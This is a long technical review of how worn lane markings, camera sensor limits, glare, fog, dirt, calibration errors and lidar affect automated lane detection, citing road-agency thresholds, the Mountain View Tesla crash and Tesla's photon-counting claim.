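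On the closed course, lane detection software generally did better with more retroreflective lines. Shorter gaps between dashes, which help at night, also helped by day. On the Minnesota test road, results were slightly worse on sections that crews had not repainted. The camera tracked lines further ahead at night than by day, which fits the view that a well-kept line has more contrast in headlights than in daylight.

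The four cars gave much coarser results. MnDOT, the state's transport department, wrote in its summary, "The system either worked or not." Dash length, line width and contrast pattern made no visible difference to how the cars drove, but on lower-quality markings the cars sometimes lost track of the lines, both by day and at night. Differences that a laboratory measure detects may therefore not affect a car until a line is quite poor.

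Most of the unwanted behaviour occurred at ramps and turning bays, where a line ends or bends away. If no dotted line continued across the opening, the cars often drifted towards it or drove into it. At exit ramps, dotted lines significantly improved the cars' position in the lane, though some drift remained. The effect was not significant at left-turn bays.

Pike and colleagues recommend dashes of 12.5 feet with gaps of 37.5 feet, which keeps Minnesota's 50-foot cycle but raises the painted share from 20 to 25 per cent. They also suggest lines 6 inches wide instead of 4. Their own data give little support for the wider lines, which did no better at night on the closed course and, unexpectedly, did worse by day.

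In *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024) collected data on the same roads before, during and after crews repainted the markings. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) and the state's transport department funded the project, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports supplied data from eight vehicles. Cameras filmed each dashboard, where a symbol shows whether the car has detected a line.

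Testing the same road before and after repainting keeps curves, kerbs and lane widths largely constant, which a comparison between different roads can't do. But new paint can change the markings' width, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity at once, so researchers couldn't tell which property caused even a clear improvement. A dashboard symbol also doesn't show how far away the system detects the markings or how confident it is.

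The videos are most useful for studying individual failures. Shaon and colleagues recorded a car mistaking a pavement joint for a lane line and, in another case, a raised kerb for one. Some cars lost the line where its type or colour changed. One car took three seconds to detect a marking again. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 83 metres in that time, so a short worn patch can switch off lane keeping over a much longer stretch of road.

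### Why no agreed threshold has emerged

Road agencies would like a single threshold below which they should repaint. One obstacle is that the most widely tested cameras are proprietary. Babić and colleagues could record Mobileye's confidence ratings but couldn't find out how the system calculates them, because the manufacturer keeps the method secret. They used a system with the EyeQ2 processor, whereas Pike and colleagues used the EyeQ4. A threshold for one generation may not hold for the next, and a software update could change it even if the car's camera stays the same.

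Another obstacle is the choice of measure. *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020), a report by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, is based on road and test-track trials. According to a summary by Babić and colleagues, it calls for a contrast ratio between line and road of 3 to 1 by day and between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 at night. The contrast ratio is the luminance contrast plus one, so 3 to 1 corresponds to a contrast of 2.0. In the example at the start of this section, only the new line would reach 3 to 1. Yet the lane departure warning in Formosa's test still worked more than 95 per cent of the time at 50 per cent fading, which would be a ratio of 2 to 1 under the same assumptions.

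The Norwegian test, which used one car and one instrument, gave night-time contrast thresholds of 2.74 to 1 on motorways and 8 to 1 on county roads. Storsæter and colleagues could not compare these reliably with the Swedish limits because the two teams used different equipment and calculated contrast differently. Nayak, Pike and Rathinam (2022) wrote in *Effect of Pavement Markings on Machine Vision Used in ADAS Functions* that no standard or benchmark existed for judging either lane markings or the software that detects them.

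Two reasonable measures can give opposite results on the same images. Biermeier and colleagues calculated contrast and an edge score, which compares the edges of a marking with all other edges on the road. For flat white markings, the average contrast was 0.67 on a dry day and 1.16 on a wet night, which suggests that the markings were easier to detect on the wet night. But the edge score dropped from 6.0 on the dry day to 1.2 on the wet night, which suggests they were much harder to detect. Water blurs the edges of the lines, and reflections from traffic signs add false edges. A threshold for contrast alone would miss both effects.

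Wet roads also change which markings have the highest contrast. The average camera contrast of flat markings fell from 5.0 on dry nights to 1.2 on wet nights, while that of markings with a raised structure fell only from 4.9 to 4.0. An agency that measured only dry retroreflectivity, the usual basis for maintenance, would have missed this difference. For lidar, retroreflectivity predicted contrast on dry and moist roads but not on wet ones. The wet test took place in light rain, so it doesn't cover heavy rain or spray.

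A system may find a line close to the car but lose it further ahead. Standard instruments measure what a driver would see 30 metres away. Biermeier and colleagues examined markings at 10 to 30 metres, and Mobileye can report distances of up to 80 metres. A lane departure warning can work with a short view, but a car that steers itself at motorway speed needs a longer one and may therefore need better markings.

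Finally, retroreflectivity readings vary between instruments, and between runs of the same one. Raj, Senske and Fletcher (2025), in *Machine Vision Approach to Retroreflectivity Measurements*, tested a camera-based retroreflectometer for the Florida Department of Transportation, which funded the study. Two runs of the same device on the same road could differ by up to 40 units. The state's existing mobile device averaged roughly 80 to 105 units lower than handheld instruments. Most of the lines were much brighter than the proposed minimum values, so the errors may be smaller on worn lines. Still, the difference between thresholds of 55 and 88 means little if two instruments can differ by more than that on the same line.

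### What road agencies require

In the United States, the FHWA issued its final rule on minimum retroreflectivity in 2022, and the rule is now Section 3A.05 of the national manual on road signs and markings. Agencies must use a maintenance method designed to keep lines at a retroreflectivity of at least 50 on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. For limits of 70 miles an hour or more, the manual recommends 100. Agencies may exempt roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day.

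Agencies had until 6 September 2026 to put a method in place, such as measuring lines regularly or repainting them after a fixed number of years. A car can still encounter a line much duller than the minimum on a road whose owner complies, because the rule did not require every line to reach the minimum by that date.

The mandatory value of 50 is slightly below the limit for medium confidence in the Croatian data, which is 54.5. A line that barely meets the requirement would leave an older Mobileye system with little margin on a dry night and perhaps none in rain. Pike and colleagues advise Minnesota to exceed the federal requirements and maintain markings on all its roads, including those the rule exempts.

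Europe has no single binding minimum for worn lines. The European Road Assessment Programme, a road safety organisation, has suggested a minimum of 150 on dry roads. Several countries already required this in 2021, according to Storsæter and colleagues. Norway's road manual specifies 150 on roads with more than 5,000 vehicles a day and 100 on the quieter county roads in the test.

| Origin | Measure | Level |
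|---|---|---|
| Babić and colleagues | Retroreflectivity, dry night | 55 for medium and 88 for high confidence; 100 recommended |
| Storsæter and colleagues | Contrast ratio, dry night | 2.74 on motorways, 8 on county roads |
| Austroads | Contrast ratio | 3 by day, 5 to 10 at night |
| FHWA rule | Retroreflectivity, dry | 50 from 35 mph; 100 recommended from 70 mph |
| European Road Assessment Programme | Retroreflectivity, dry | 150 suggested |

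These requirements largely reflect the needs of human drivers, as the standard measurement shows. The instrument reproduces the path of light from a headlamp 65 centimetres above the road to a line 30 metres ahead and back to an eye at a height of 1.2 metres. A camera behind the rear-view mirror sits near that height, so the measurement is relevant to it too. But the eye adapts to bright and dark scenes in ways that a camera with fixed limits on its pixel values cannot, and a driver can use the rest of the scene to interpret a faint line.

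### Automated surveys of marking condition

A minimum value is useful only if agencies know which lines fall below it. The Florida device covers the full width of a lane in one pass at highway speed, and its retroreflectivity readings were repeatable. But its contrast readings changed through the day with cloud, glare and shadow, and Raj and colleagues judged that maintenance crews could not act on them. This is a problem for proposals to replace retroreflectivity with contrast as the main standard for cameras.

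Cars with lane keeping can also report where they fail to detect the lane line. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* (2021) describes a case study that used such data to prioritize marking maintenance on more than 5,000 miles of interstate highway in Indiana. This approach directly tests whether cars can detect the markings, including effects that no instrument measures. But a single failure may be caused by a dirty windscreen or low sun, so repeated failures by several cars at the same place are better evidence of poor markings. Differences between manufacturers' systems still complicate any comparison.

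Smartphones are a cheaper option. Chowdhury and colleagues collected 63,839 dashcam frames with GPS positions in South Texas and used them to calculate the contrast and continuity scores described in the previous section. They recorded only by day, in clear or moderately cloudy weather. The scores could help an agency find broken or pale lines, but a line that has lost its glass beads may score well by day and still be nearly invisible in headlights.

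### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot switched on left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2020.

The crash happened at a left-hand exit, where a widening triangle of paved road, called a gore, separates the exit from the through lanes and ends at a barrier. The car was in the through lane beside the gore, where the painted lines were faded. Autopilot steered left into the gore without alerting the driver. With a car no longer ahead of it, the Tesla sped up from about 62 miles an hour towards its set speed of 75 and hit the barrier at about 71. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and neither it nor the driver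 braked.

The Board concluded that Autopilot steered the car out of the correct lane because of limitations in the software that processes camera images. Its statement of probable cause also cites the driver's failure to respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The Board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver attention as a contributing factor.

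Worn lane markings do not appear in that statement as a cause or a contributing factor. The Board did criticise the upkeep of the road, but over a crash cushion in front of the barrier that had been damaged 11 days earlier and was still unrepaired. It concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The car's path resembles what happens when a system follows a line that belongs to another lane. Faded paint beside the through lane would make this error more likely, but the crash alone is not evidence that fresh paint would have prevented it. The Minnesota tests suggest that a junction's layout can be enough to cause this error, since some 2022-model cars drifted towards exit ramps even when a dotted line marked the edge of the through lane. Pike and colleagues recommend well-maintained lines and dotted extensions at exits, and suggest chevrons inside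 long, wide gores so that a lane-keeping system disengages instead of treating the space as a lane.

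## How light, weather and dirt spoil the camera image

Fresh paint helps a lane detector only if the difference in brightness between line and asphalt reaches the image. The light first passes through air, a protective window and a lens, and then a sensor and a processor turn it into numbers. Each stage can weaken the difference or mask it with stray light.

### From light to numbers

Photons (particles of light) that hit a camera pixel release electrons, which the pixel stores until the exposure ends. A converter then turns the stored charge into a number. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on object detection, calls the grid of these numbers a RAW image. An image signal processor (ISP) converts it into an ordinary colour image, typically with 256 brightness levels per colour.

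A pixel can hold only so many electrons, perhaps 10,000 if it is small, before it saturates. At the dark end, random variation in the electronics, one form of noise, hides very weak signals. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a sensor can record, usually given in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀ (brightest / darkest)

A pixel that can record at most 10,000 electrons and has a noise floor of 2 has a dynamic range of 5,000 to 1, or 74 decibels. Night roads can exceed this. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) simulates driving scenes from the light source to the finished image, with headlights and streetlights up to 100,000 times as bright as dark areas nearby. That is 100 decibels, so a single exposure with this pixel would lose detail in either the lights or the dark areas.

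The exposure time determines whether the camera loses detail in the bright or the dark parts of the scene. Cameras usually set it from the brightness of previous frames, which works as long as the light changes slowly. In a tunnel, the camera needs a long exposure to record the dim road, which turns the exit into a white patch with no visible lines. As the exit fills more of the image, the camera shortens the exposure and the lines inside the tunnel darken. If the adjustment lags by 0.3 seconds, a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 9 metres while its images are badly exposed.

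### Darkness and noise

Even a perfect sensor would produce grainy images at night, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the number varies from frame to frame by about √n. Liu and colleagues estimate that, in large parts of a night scene, a small pixel behind a typical lens collects only a few dozen photons during a 16-millisecond exposure.

With 36 photons from the road, the random variation is 6. A line with a luminance contrast of 0.5 returns 54 photons, and the difference of 18 is three times the variation. A badly worn line with a contrast of 0.1 returns about 40, and the difference of about 4 is smaller than the variation. Four times the exposure would give 144 photons from the road with a variation of 12, and the worn line's difference would rise to 14, just above the variation.

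However, longer exposures blur moving scenes. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car moves 48 centimetres in 16 milliseconds and 1.9 metres in 64 milliseconds. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing software that locates a vehicle from camera images, calculates blur from speed and exposure time this way. On a straight road, lane lines blur less than most objects because they move along their own length in the image. The ends of the dashes smear, but the sides stay fairly sharp.

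Turning is worse for lane lines, and the toolkit's blur model leaves it out. When a car turns at 10 degrees a second in a city bend, a 64-millisecond exposure smears the image sideways by about 7 pixels in a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view. A 15-centimetre line is only about 2 pixels wide at 50 metres, so this blur would cut its contrast to less than a third of its original value.

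### Sensors with a wider range

Engineers extend a camera's dynamic range by recording the same scene at different exposures or levels of amplification. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes cameras that combine short, medium and long exposures. In video, taking two exposures per image halves the frame rate or the resolution, unless the sensor can read each pixel at two levels of amplification. According to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), leading automotive sensors had reached a dynamic range of 120 decibels, or a million to one, but reflections from cars and the road could still saturate them.

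Another design puts a large and a small light detector in each pixel. Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor in which the small detector is 100 times less sensitive. At a tunnel exit, the large detector saturates while the small one still records differences in brightness, so the combined image shows both the inside of the tunnel and the road outside.

Liu and colleagues found little benefit in their overall results. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all confidence levels. It stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose from 0.224 to 0.244 for people, an increase they did not consider significant. They argue that large gains in rare scenes, such as tunnel exits, don't show up in the average. That is plausible, since most scenes don't need the extra range, but they support it with example images, not separate detection scores for those scenes.

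They also simulated a sensor that leaves some pixels without a colour filter. A colour filter blocks about two thirds of the light, so the clear pixels collect more in the dark. Average precision for cars at night was 0.35 with this sensor, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary one.

### Glare and stray light

A lens should send all the light from one point in the scene to one point on the sensor, but a small share scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening, or bounces between the glass surfaces. This stray light causes the streaks, spots and haze known as lens flare.

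Stray light adds about the same amount to a lane marking and the road beside it, so their difference stays the same while the background gets brighter. If S is the stray light,

contrast = (L_marking − L_road) / (L_road + S)

When S is four times the brightness of the road, the contrast of fresh paint drops from 2.0 to 0.4, and the contrast of worn paint drops from 0.4 to 0.08.

A tiny share of the light is enough to cause this if the source is very bright. According to Liu and colleagues, a modern coated lens surface typically reflects less than 1 per cent of the light. Light must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor as a reflection, so a reflection normally carries less than one ten-thousandth of the original light. But if a headlight is 100,000 times as bright as the dark road, a sharp reflection with one ten-thousandth of its brightness would still be ten times as bright as the road.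 Most reflections are out of focus and therefore fainter, but they cover a larger part of the image.

The sun can cause glare even when it is outside the picture. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), which uses a camera that monitors trucks as they reverse into a loading bay, notes that light from just outside or near the field of view often causes the most trouble. The angles at which this happens depend on the lens design, the coatings and the strength of the light. The paper concludes that a simulator can't test this reliably and uses a scale-model truck with a real camera instead.

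No single exposure suits both a dark road and the area around a car's headlights. Liu and colleagues compared photographs from a phone camera with simulated images of a similar night scene, in which a cyclist or motorcyclist rode in front of a car's headlights. As the exposure increased from 5 to 40 milliseconds, the riders became easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlights covered much of them.

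Software can remove some stray light. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes glare with a glare spread function, which specifies how the lens distributes light from a single point over the rest of the image. If Y is the recorded image, X the image without glare, G this function and n the noise, then

Y = G ∗ X + n

where ∗ means that each point of X spreads out according to G and the results add up. If G is known, a program can estimate X by running the calculation backwards. It needs the true brightness of the sources for this, and the brightest sources are the ones that saturate the sensor. A pixel that shows the sun contains only the sensor's maximum value, so a program that takes this value literally will subtract far too little glare.

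Researchers have measured the effect on image quality more often than the effect on detection. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights disrupt driver-assistance cameras, notes this gap and adds that earlier work mostly used steady streetlights, single images and ordinary cameras. In its tests, tracking objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem. Glare from a low sun lasts much longer than a flash, so tracking would have to cover a longer interruption.

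### Fog and dust

Fog weakens contrast before light reaches the car. Its droplets scatter some of the light from the road out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight into it, which lays a bright veil over the scene. Koschmieder's law, named after the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, describes both effects:

recorded brightness = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here J is the brightness of an object in clear air, d its distance in metres and A the brightness of the fog. The coefficient β says how quickly the fog removes light. If the fog is as bright as the road, the contrast of a line at distance d is

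C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

where C₀ is its contrast in clear air. The usual definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, β is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres.

At a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03, so a line 50 metres ahead keeps e^(−1.5), or about 22 per cent, of its contrast. Contrast drops from 2.0 to 0.45 for fresh paint and from 0.4 to 0.09 for worn paint. The effects of wear and fog multiply, because the worn line starts with a fifth of the fresh line's contrast and fog reduces both by the same factor.

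If a detector needs a contrast of 0.2, it can find the fresh line up to 77 metres ahead but the worn line only up to 23 metres. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers those distances in 2.6 and 0.8 seconds. Both lines would be well above the required contrast in clear air, so a road that causes no trouble on a clear day can become unusable in fog.

Even these figures are optimistic by day, because fog is usually brighter than asphalt. If the fog is three times as bright as the road, it brightens the background enough to reduce the fresh line's contrast at 50 metres to about 0.17 instead of 0.45, and the worn line's to about 0.03. At night, much of the veil comes from the car's own headlights, so it is uneven and the formula with a single value of A is only a rough guide.

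A lane line may still stand out from the asphalt when fog makes its contrast faint, because fog weakens the texture of the road just as much. But the camera's noise stays the same, and as the fog thickens, it eventually exceeds the remaining difference between the line and the road.

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) tested how much of this faint evidence a trained detector can use. They rendered the same computer-generated drives in clear air and in three densities of fog, and trained a standard object detector to find vehicles up to 100 metres away. They trained one version only on clear images and a separate version on each density of fog. They also tested the clear-image detector on foggy images that had been passed through a 2009 filter that restores contrast. In clear air, the detector trained on clear images had an average precision of 0.692.

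| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m (from the formula) | Trained on clear images | Clear training, contrast filter | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 41% | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 22% | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

At a visibility of 100 metres, the detector trained on clear images lost a third of its score, and training on foggy images recovered the whole loss. The images still contained the information the detector needed, so the loss came from distribution shift. At 50 metres, training on foggy images recovered most of the loss. Panwar and colleagues attribute the remainder to vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away, which the fog had hidden completely.

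The fog-trained detector did better at 100 metres of visibility than the original did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to fog hiding distracting background detail while every labelled vehicle remained within the visibility distance. Real fog is patchier than simulated fog, and a vehicle is a much larger target than a lane line, so these scores probably overestimate how much training could help detect worn markings.

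Processing can make an image look better to people without making it better for a detector. Panwar and colleagues trained a neural network to remove the fog. Its output was far closer to the clear originals than the 2009 filter's, but detection was no better overall. The filter produced unnatural images but strengthened outlines, which the detector could use. Neither method could restore vehicles that had left no trace in the foggy image.

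Fog studies are hard to compare because they label fog density differently. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses a β of 0.03 for "light fog" and 0.12 for "very heavy fog". If these values are per metre, as is usual, they correspond to visibilities of 100 and 25 metres. Panwar and colleagues call fog with a visibility of 100 metres "moderate".

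Dust follows the same law but is spread less evenly. A truck on a dry road may raise a cloud only 10 metres deep, with clear air on both sides. If β is 0.3 inside the cloud, the contrast of a lane line behind it falls to 5 per cent, whether the line is 5 or 50 metres beyond the cloud. Dust clouds can also appear within a second or two, which leaves a car less time to slow down than gradually thickening fog does.

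### Rain, wet roads and snow

Raindrops in the air blur and weaken the image, and spray from other vehicles acts like a patch of fog. The wet road can be a bigger problem for lane detection than either. A dry road scatters light in all directions, but a film of water also reflects it like a mirror. When the car drives towards a low sun, this reflection can be brighter than the paint. Zhang and colleagues, who included simulated reflections in their tests of lane detectors, note that the reflected sun can completely hide markings on a wet road.

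At night, reflected streetlights form long bright streaks on the road. They are often white or yellow, like lane lines, so a detector can't rely on colour to reject them. Movement is a better clue, because a reflection moves across the road surface as the car approaches while paint stays in place. A detector that processes one image at a time can't measure this movement.

Snow that covers a lane line removes it from the image, just as complete wear does. A thin or broken layer is more misleading, because tyre tracks leave long edges between white snow and dark asphalt that resemble lane lines. On such roads, cars need other sources of evidence, which the next section covers.

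### Dirt and damage on the camera

Dirt on the camera, unlike fog, stays in the same part of every image, and it is far too close to be in focus. A speck 1 millimetre across in front of a lens opening 2 millimetres wide appears as a soft, dim spot, because it blocks only about a quarter of the light from the directions it covers. The spot does little harm to the image of a lane line, because it darkens the line and the road by the same proportion, which leaves their contrast unchanged. A lump of mud or a squashed insect wider than the lens opening can block the view behind it entirely.

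Pale dust can do more harm than its size suggests because, in sunlight, it scatters stray light into the lens. A dusty camera may therefore work well under cloud but fail after the car turns towards the sun. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* represents dirt as 15 to 150 dark, blurred spots, which reproduce blocked light but not this scattering. A system that passes such a test could still have trouble with a dusty lens in sunlight.

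Water droplets act like small, badly shaped lenses, and both droplets and condensation smear the image. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates this at three levels of severity by blurring images in one direction and adding drops. The smearing reduces sharpness and local contrast but leaves the overall scene recognisable. Fine details fade first. If blur widens a distant line from 2 pixels to 6, its contrast falls to a third, while a nearby truck hardly changes.

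Water inside the housing is harder to remove because no wiper can reach it. Possenti and colleagues note that it can also cause a short circuit and disable the camera. Scratches are permanent. A fine scratch blocks very little light, but like dust it scatters bright light across the image.

Single dead pixels rarely matter, because the ISP can fill in their values from their neighbours. A failed row or column is more serious, because it leaves a straight line through the image that a lane detector may register as a lane marking. Since the line stays fixed in the image while the scene moves, software can find it by comparing frames from different places.

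Few public measurements show how much real dirt lowers detection scores. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) calls a shortage of data the common obstacle to research on blocked lenses. The car-parts supplier Valeo eased this shortage with WoodScape, the first public dataset of images from dirty cameras. Simulated dirt is easier to produce, but it includes only the effects its designers thought of.

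### A camera that points the wrong way

A camera can produce a perfect image and still cause a steering error if it no longer points in its stored direction. If it has turned sideways, which engineers call a yaw error, the resulting position error is

sideways error = distance × tan(yaw error)

At 50 metres, a one-degree error shifts the lane's apparent position by 50 × 0.0175, or about 0.9 metres, which is slightly more than the 85-centimetre margin in the earlier steering examples. At 10 metres the shift is only 17 centimetres, so the lane close to the car still appears roughly in the right place. The left and right lines shift together, so the lane keeps its normal width and checking the width won't reveal the fault.

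An upward or downward tilt mainly affects distance estimates. A camera 1.5 metres above a flat road sees a point 50 metres ahead at 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the stored tilt is wrong by one degree, the system places this point at 32 or 120 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Braking, hills and heavy luggage all tilt a car, so engineers can't rely on a value measured once in the factory.

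Many systems therefore correct the stored angles while driving. Parallel lane lines appear to meet at a point on the horizon, and the position of this point in the image shows where the camera is pointing. The method works best on straight roads with clear lines. On a long stretch with worn markings, the system loses the lines it steers by and one of its ways to check the camera's angles.

### Keeping the lens clean

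The simplest protection is to put the camera behind the windscreen, in the area the wipers sweep. Cameras on the sides and back of a car have no wipers and need their own cleaning. Manufacturers can add small washer nozzles for mud and heaters for ice and condensation.

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) proposes blowing air to keep rain off the camera, and reviews several alternatives. Water-repellent coatings make drops roll off, while water-attracting ones spread them into a thin film that distorts the image less. An ultrasonic cleaner vibrates the lens cover fast enough to throw drops off. Shop-bought sprays also repel water, but only temporarily. According to the paper, industrial systems work well but cost too much for ordinary cars, and software can only partly compensate for a blocked lens.

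Each cleaning method suits certain kinds of dirt. Air can blow away fresh drops but is unlikely to remove a dried insect, which needs liquid and perhaps wiping. Washer fluid briefly blurs the image and can run out. Wiping a gritty lens can scratch it permanently. None of these methods helps with fog, low sun or condensation inside the housing.

### Tesla's "direct photon counting"

Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone, so glare matters more to it than to a car with other sensors. On an earnings call in April 2025, the analyst Colin Langan asked how the company would deal with sun glare, fog and dust (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Chief executive Elon Musk answered that glare does not blind the camera, because Tesla uses "direct photon counting" and bypasses the image signal processor (ISP), which he said washes out the image and adds noise. Without that processing,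 he said, "you can drive pretty much straight at the sun". He also said that the system can see in what looks like complete darkness, and that it probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

The claim often appears in a more absolute form, that the technique eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That wording comes from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in a summary of Tesla's public statements. Musk did not use those words on the call, although he answered "Yeah" when Langan asked whether the camera can see with direct glare on it.

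"Photon counting" is a loose term. Some specialised sensors register individual photons, but Musk's description fits an ordinary image sensor whose RAW values go straight into the neural network. The idea was several years old. 42how's *kill the isp teslas pure vision pathway makes a critical leap* (2022) discussed Tesla's plan to remove the ISP, and Musk said the breakthrough came "some time ago".

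A lane line can be missing from a washed-out image even though the sensor recorded it. A sensor with a wide dynamic range might record a value of 40,000 for a sunlit road and 48,000 for a line on it. An image signal processor (ISP) that has to fit the scene into 256 levels may turn everything above 30,000 into pure white. The line then disappears from the ordinary image but remains in the RAW data with a contrast of 0.2.

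RAW data can help in the dark for a similar reason. If an ISP divided a range of 10,000 electrons evenly into 256 levels, each level would cover 39 electrons, so rounding could erase the difference of 18 electrons between road and line in the night example above. Real ISPs give more levels to dark areas, which reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. *Dark-ISP* (2025) reports better detection than earlier methods on three sets of low-light RAW images. It replaces the standard ISP with a small processing step trained together with the detector, so its gains come from better processing rather than from skipping it.

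Other research gives more limited support. A 2017 study by Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson found that skipping most ISP stages saved power and preserved the accuracy of neural networks rather than improving it, according to a review in *RAWild* (2026). *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) explains that RAW values cluster at the dark or bright end of the range, which can make training unstable. *ILLRAW* adds that many earlier RAW detectors performed poorly because their designs did not suit the data. Tesla chooses its own cameras and can record training data with them, so it may overcome these difficulties more easily than academic teams.

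Bypassing the ISP can't help once a pixel is full. If each pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons, and glare would produce 15,000 for the road and 15,500 for the line, both get the same RAW value. A shorter exposure or a less sensitive detector in the same pixel could prevent this with or without an ISP, because both change how the sensor records light.

Stray light remains a problem even below that limit. In a pixel that collects 400 electrons from the road and 500 from a worn line, the random variation on the road is about 20, so the difference of 100 stands out clearly. If stray light adds 8,100 electrons to both, for totals of 8,500 and 8,600, the difference is still 100 but the variation grows to about 92. Software can subtract the stray light if its exact amount is known, but the added random variation remains. Averaging many pixels along the line can still reveal it, but a distant line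 covers fewer pixels. As glare increases, the system therefore has to be closer to find the line, until it cannot find it at all. Random variation also limits detection in fog, which weakens contrast before the light reaches the camera.

The public evidence doesn't show how often the technique works. *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Tesla North, relays the company's account of how its networks reconstruct a scene that looks like pure glare to a person. A few successful scenes can't establish a failure rate. A fair test would process the same drives with and without the ISP and compare detection at different sun angles, including scenes with saturated pixels and a dirty windscreen.

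Tesla may have such data. In July 2025 it gave NHTSA a presentation on the technique, which included data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked material because, it said, release would help competitors. Companies often give this reason, but outside researchers cannot check the claim without the material.

In March 2026, when NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility to the next stage, it wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed "the update" or which vehicles had it. The passage mentions both photon counting and a change to the software that detects impaired cameras, so it is not entirely clear which the agency meant. The crashes it reviewed can't show whether photon counting works, because the report doesn't establish which of the cars were using it.

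## What lidar, radar and maps add, and where they fail too

Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so darkness and a low sun affect them far less than a camera. A stored map can supply the position of a lane line that no sensor can detect. All three help a car stay in its lane when the camera fails, but fog, water, snow and roadworks limit them too.

### How lidar finds paint

Paint is at most a few millimetres thick, so a lidar can't pick out a lane line by its shape. It uses the strength of the returned pulse instead. White paint reflects more laser light than asphalt, and the glass beads in a marking send some of that light straight back to the car, as they do with headlight beams. A lane line appears as a narrow strip of strong returns. Wear removes both paint and beads, which weakens those returns.

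The returns also weaken with distance. For a rough surface without beads,

returned strength ∝ reflectivity × cos(angle) / distance²

where the angle is 0 if the pulse hits the surface head-on. On a flat road, cos(angle) is the sensor's height divided by the distance, so the strength falls with the cube of the distance. Asphalt 40 metres away returns a pulse only 1/64 as strong as asphalt 10 metres away. Software has to correct for this before it can compare paint with road.

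The measurements also spread out with distance. Suppose a lidar 2 metres above the road has 128 beams spaced evenly over 40 degrees. Neighbouring beams hit the road about 28 centimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres and 4.4 metres apart at 40 metres, where a three-metre dash can lie entirely between two beams. Many sensors pack their beams more closely near the horizon, which makes these gaps smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

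### Fog, rain, snow and a dirty window

A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so its strength falls by a factor of e^(−2βd), where β is the fog coefficient from the previous section and d is the distance to the target. At a visibility of 100 metres, a pulse reflected from 50 metres away returns with about 5 per cent of its clear-air strength. Returns from paint and asphalt weaken by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same until they become too weak to register. The return from asphalt, which reflects less, usually disappears first. Droplets close to the car also return echoes, which can look like an obstacle. A filter that removes these echoes may remove real objects too.

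Raindrops weaken the pulse less than dense fog does, but the wet road causes more trouble than the drops. A film of water covers the beads and, because the beam hits the road at a shallow angle, reflects it away from the car. Falling snowflakes add scattered false points, and snow on the ground hides paint from a laser as completely as from a camera.

The pulse also passes through the sensor's window twice, so if a film of dirt lets through 70 per cent of the light each way, only 49 per cent remains. Because returns from the road fall with the cube of the distance, this shortens the range at which the lidar can detect asphalt by about a fifth. Water drops on the window bend the beam, so points appear in the wrong place.

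### A lidar lane finder on German roads

Two studies from November 2025 tested lidar for lane finding, one on real roads and the other in simulated snow. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) describes about 34,800 scans from 29 one-minute drives in Germany, recorded with a 128-beam lidar on the roof. Of the drives, 24 were on motorways. The weather was sunny on 22 drives and rainy on 5, and none took place at night, in fog or in snow.

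Their program arranges the points in a top view of the road, divided into 5-centimetre cells, that covers up to 40 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side. A neural network labels each cell as white line, yellow line or background. The program then stretches the view along the road and squeezes it sideways, which separates neighbouring lines. Finally, it groups nearby line cells and fits a curve to each group.

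On six test drives, the program's lines had an average F1 score of 81 per cent when compared with the labels cell by cell. On a measure that Beránek and colleagues designed, which accepts a sideways error of up to 20 centimetres, the average was 85 per cent. (These figures follow the paper's results table. Its text gives 81 per cent for the 20-centimetre measure.) Five drives scored between 77 and 88 per cent cell by cell, and the sixth scored 61. The test driving lasted only six minutes in total, so one difficult minute changes the average noticeably.

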